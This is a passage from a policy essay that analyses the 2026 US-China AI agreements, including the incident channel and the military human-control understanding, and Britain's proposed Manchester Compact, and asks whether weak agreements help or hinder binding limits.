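A halt to development requires the most belief in the danger, because governments give up the gains from development immediately and benefit only if the danger is real. A sceptical government might still sign, either to stop a leading country from getting further ahead or to preserve its own lead, but two rivals who signed for these reasons could hardly both be right about who benefits. Disputes would begin at once over whether better software for existing models counts as development. They would resume when someone proposed lifting the halt, because scientists would have to agree that it was safe to continue.

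### What Washington and Beijing signed in September

The Washington summit of September 2026 produced agreements on AI that did not require either leader to believe in the danger of misalignment. The seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the White House's fact sheet.

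The main difference is the name of the technology. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Neither government had to say whether the risks outweighed the benefits, or what the risks were.

Neither text limits what anyone may build. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments can be specific when they want to be, since the same summit produced a Chinese plan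 to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in each of the next two years.

In talks before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. A sceptic could easily accept that threshold, but it might exclude an escape that did little damage, the sort of incident alignment researchers would most like to study.

The two governments also disagree about whether their dialogue should lead to global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Asked whether the bilateral talks were enough, a Chinese spokesperson said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). A month later, Foreign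 Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations shortly before the summit (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Including AI in trade consultations makes it easier to exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs, which a sceptical government might want, but a dispute over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks.

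ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. It quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the new working-level contacts as an effort to make stable relations depend less on the two leaders personally. The same effort included a planned agreement between the two militaries on crisis communication. These contacts could be valuable even if the sceptics are right about AI.

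### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November, nine days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report). That would have taken them from notification to shared testing.

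Their accounts of the meeting are less definite. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should communicate and coordinate more on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article reports this as Xi's view, not as a joint decision. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches.

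The most concrete claim came from Bessent, who said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. His description of the agreement varied within one interview, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the others.

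Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported more than a week later that neither side had explained how it would work. China may have chosen not to publicise it, since Xi's general call for human control is consistent with what Bessent described. But it is hard for anyone else to hold either party to an agreement that only one of them has described in public.

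Neither Xinhua's account nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions an exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel. The promised November exchange may have been the leaders' own conversation. A Yonhap report carried by The Korea Times had interpreted the September fact sheet that way. On the public record, then, the Shenzhen meeting added a statement about military AI and a wish for unspecified guardrails.

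Countries can agree on military control without a common estimate of the risk. A general who dismisses the risk of extinction still doesn't want a machine to start a war. Bessent stressed that the understanding had nothing to do with competition over AI and would not be affected by it. That separation made the understanding easier to accept, but it also makes it weak evidence of whether either country would give up an advantage.

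### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants more countries to join an agreement of this sort. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

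Most of the published outline requires little agreement about probabilities. Disclosure resembles incident notification, and independent checks could develop into shared testing. "Beneficial use" gives countries that care more about access to AI than about its dangers a reason to join. Human oversight could be a mild principle or a strict limit, depending on who decides that a system has too little of it. Burnham has warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. Such self-improvement could serve as a trigger, but the outline attaches no automatic consequence to it.

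The G20 includes the United States, China and the European Union, so its members could reach most of the leading developers. But it works by consensus, and Stan reports that the United States has asked it not to govern AI. Burnham will probably have to choose between a text that the United States can sign and one that imposes restraints. A compact limited to disclosure would be easier to defend to a sceptic, because companies would have to report facts whether or not they accepted a theory about what caused them.

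### Could small agreements replace serious ones?

A leader who signs a hotline agreement can announce that the problem is under control, and voters may stop asking for more. Bessent listed the military understanding among the major achievements of Trump's trip, although neither government has published its terms. Negotiations on a voluntary compact could also delay binding domestic rules. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

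The indirect effect of a small agreement can easily outweigh its direct benefit. In the invented table, notification removes 1% of the risk and a triggered limit removes 50%. Signing the first would therefore increase the expected risk if it lowered the chance of ever getting the second by more than two percentage points. If it raised that chance by two points, the total benefit would be twice the direct benefit.

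Weak first agreements have sometimes led to stronger ones and sometimes not. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research and exchange information on the ozone layer but did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol, which did, followed two years later. At the Rio summit in 1992, governments adopted non-binding principles on forests, which never led to a treaty. The ozone negotiators had a convention that provided for later protocols, and two months after they agreed on it, British scientists published their discovery of the hole over Antarctica. The forest negotiators had much less to build on, so the weak text may have been a result of their failure rather than its cause.

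Refusing small agreements in the hope of a better one would also be a gamble. There is little sign that Trump would have accepted limits in September if Xi had turned down the incident channel. The objection is much stronger against a small agreement that produces no information. If the two governments keep every alert secret, scientists will learn nothing from them, and neither camp will have reason to revise its estimate. Publishing even a yearly count with a short description of each incident could supply some of the evidence from real systems that sceptics have been asking for.
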